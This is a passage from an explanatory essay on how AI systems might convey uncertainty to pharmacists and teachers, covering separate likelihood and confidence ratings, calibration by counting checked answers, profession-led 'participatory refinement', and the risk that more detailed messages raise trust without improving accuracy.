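The chatbot recommended that the pharmacist give 2 g of cefepime every 12 hours, with a stated confidence of 90%. Here is how the answer might look if it gave likelihood and confidence separately, using the ICD 203 bands and invented ratings.

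| Part | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Dose | 2 g every 12 hours |
| Likelihood | This dose is likely (55–80%) to fall within the range that the hospital's kidney specialists would accept. |
| Confidence in that estimate | Low. The hospital has checked only ten answers about patients who pass no urine. |
| What could change the answer | Whether the patient starts dialysis tomorrow |

This version gives the pharmacist much more information than the original. It includes what would make the answer right, a warning that the estimate rests on little evidence, and a question for her to ask the ward. But every line could be wrong, so each needs to be tested separately.

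Like any confidence score, the likelihood needs a record showing that answers with that rating are right 55% to 80% of the time for patients like this one. The hospital's software could use the same record to fill in part of the confidence rating, by counting checked answers instead of asking the model to rate its own confidence. If seven of ten similar answers were right, the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. If 140 of 200 were right, the range would narrow to 63% to 76%.

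Counting won't show whether the dosing research is any good. The model could look up a GRADE rating if a panel had published one, but otherwise it would have to judge the research itself. The hospital could test these judgments by tracking whether specialists revise low-confidence answers more often than high-confidence ones as new research appears, as they should if the ratings mean anything. The hospital would also have to watch for a model that rates nearly everything "moderate", as the analysts seem to have done, or whose two ratings always rise and fall together, because in either case the extra line would add nothing.

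A pharmacist can test the last line by telling the chatbot that dialysis will start tomorrow and seeing whether the dose changes. If it doesn't, the chatbot has either named something that doesn't affect its answer or failed to use the new information. ConfiDx had trouble naming missing evidence, which suggests that this line would often be wrong, although it may be the most useful of the four.

### Letting a profession choose the form

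Delacroix and colleagues want professions to decide collectively which scales and wording to use and which situations should trigger a warning, instead of leaving these choices to developers or to each user's settings. They call this process participatory refinement.

A team of physicians, ethicists and patient advocates would decide when a system should raise the possibility of domestic abuse and how it should word the message. They would keep revising the messages based on how they worked in practice. Teachers and subject experts would do the same for essay feedback. The software would learn from changes the group had agreed on, not from individual preferences, and would help the group compare ways of expressing doubt.

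Delacroix and colleagues propose signals such as a "contestability indicator", which would show which parts of a system's feedback concern culturally contested interpretation and which concern technical writing. Open-ended questions would accompany it. For the essay that received 14 out of 20 with 90% confidence, the indicator might mark the spelling corrections as technical and the comments on the heroine's silence as contested. One accompanying question might be how the novel's religious tradition would affect the student's reading. The teacher would then have a reason to read the essay herself and perhaps to bring it to the department meeting.

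A school could test the indicator without turning the interpretation into a percentage. Several teachers would comment on the same essays separately, and the school would check whether they disagreed more about the parts the system had marked as contested. If the system marked every comment about meaning as contested, it would repeat the problem in the dosing test, where Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 answers. The school's test could not detect a reading that every teacher now rejects but that the profession later accepts.

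An obvious objection is that collective deliberation takes time, while organisations usually adopt AI to save it. Delacroix and colleagues accept this, but reply that in healthcare, education and the courts, such discussion maintains professional standards and so is part of the work. If ten teachers met for two hours, six times a year, they would spend 120 hours, as much as the earlier marking system saved on 24 sets of essays. A small school might not recover that time, but an examination board could spread it over thousands of sets. The reply is also more convincing for suspected abuse than for routine doses, where looking up the answer usually settles the matter.

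The proposal is also untested. Delacroix and colleagues describe no profession that has refined an AI system in this way, and the closest precedents had mixed results. Climate scientists from different fields agreed on a common scheme at a two-day meeting in 2010, while the intelligence agencies spent years revising their guidance and still disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Neither group was designing messages for a chatbot. A professional group could also settle on wording that suits its senior members, and the system would then repeat their view to everyone else.

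The most serious risk is that people will trust a more detailed message more even when it is no more accurate. People who saw a score for each step checked less and were right no more often. Cited passages made physicians more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong, and longer explanations made members of the public more confident without helping them spot errors. A message about a gap in the evidence sounds as if it came from a careful colleague, even if the model has missed the real gap.

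A hospital could measure this risk before adopting the two-part answer. It would show pharmacists the same set of right and wrong doses, half with a plain percentage and half with the two-part answer, assigned at random. The pharmacists would choose a dose before and after seeing each answer, so the hospital could calculate how often they accepted good corrections and how often they resisted bad ones. If they resisted no more of the wrong doses with the two-part answer, the extra reading time would not have helped them catch more errors.
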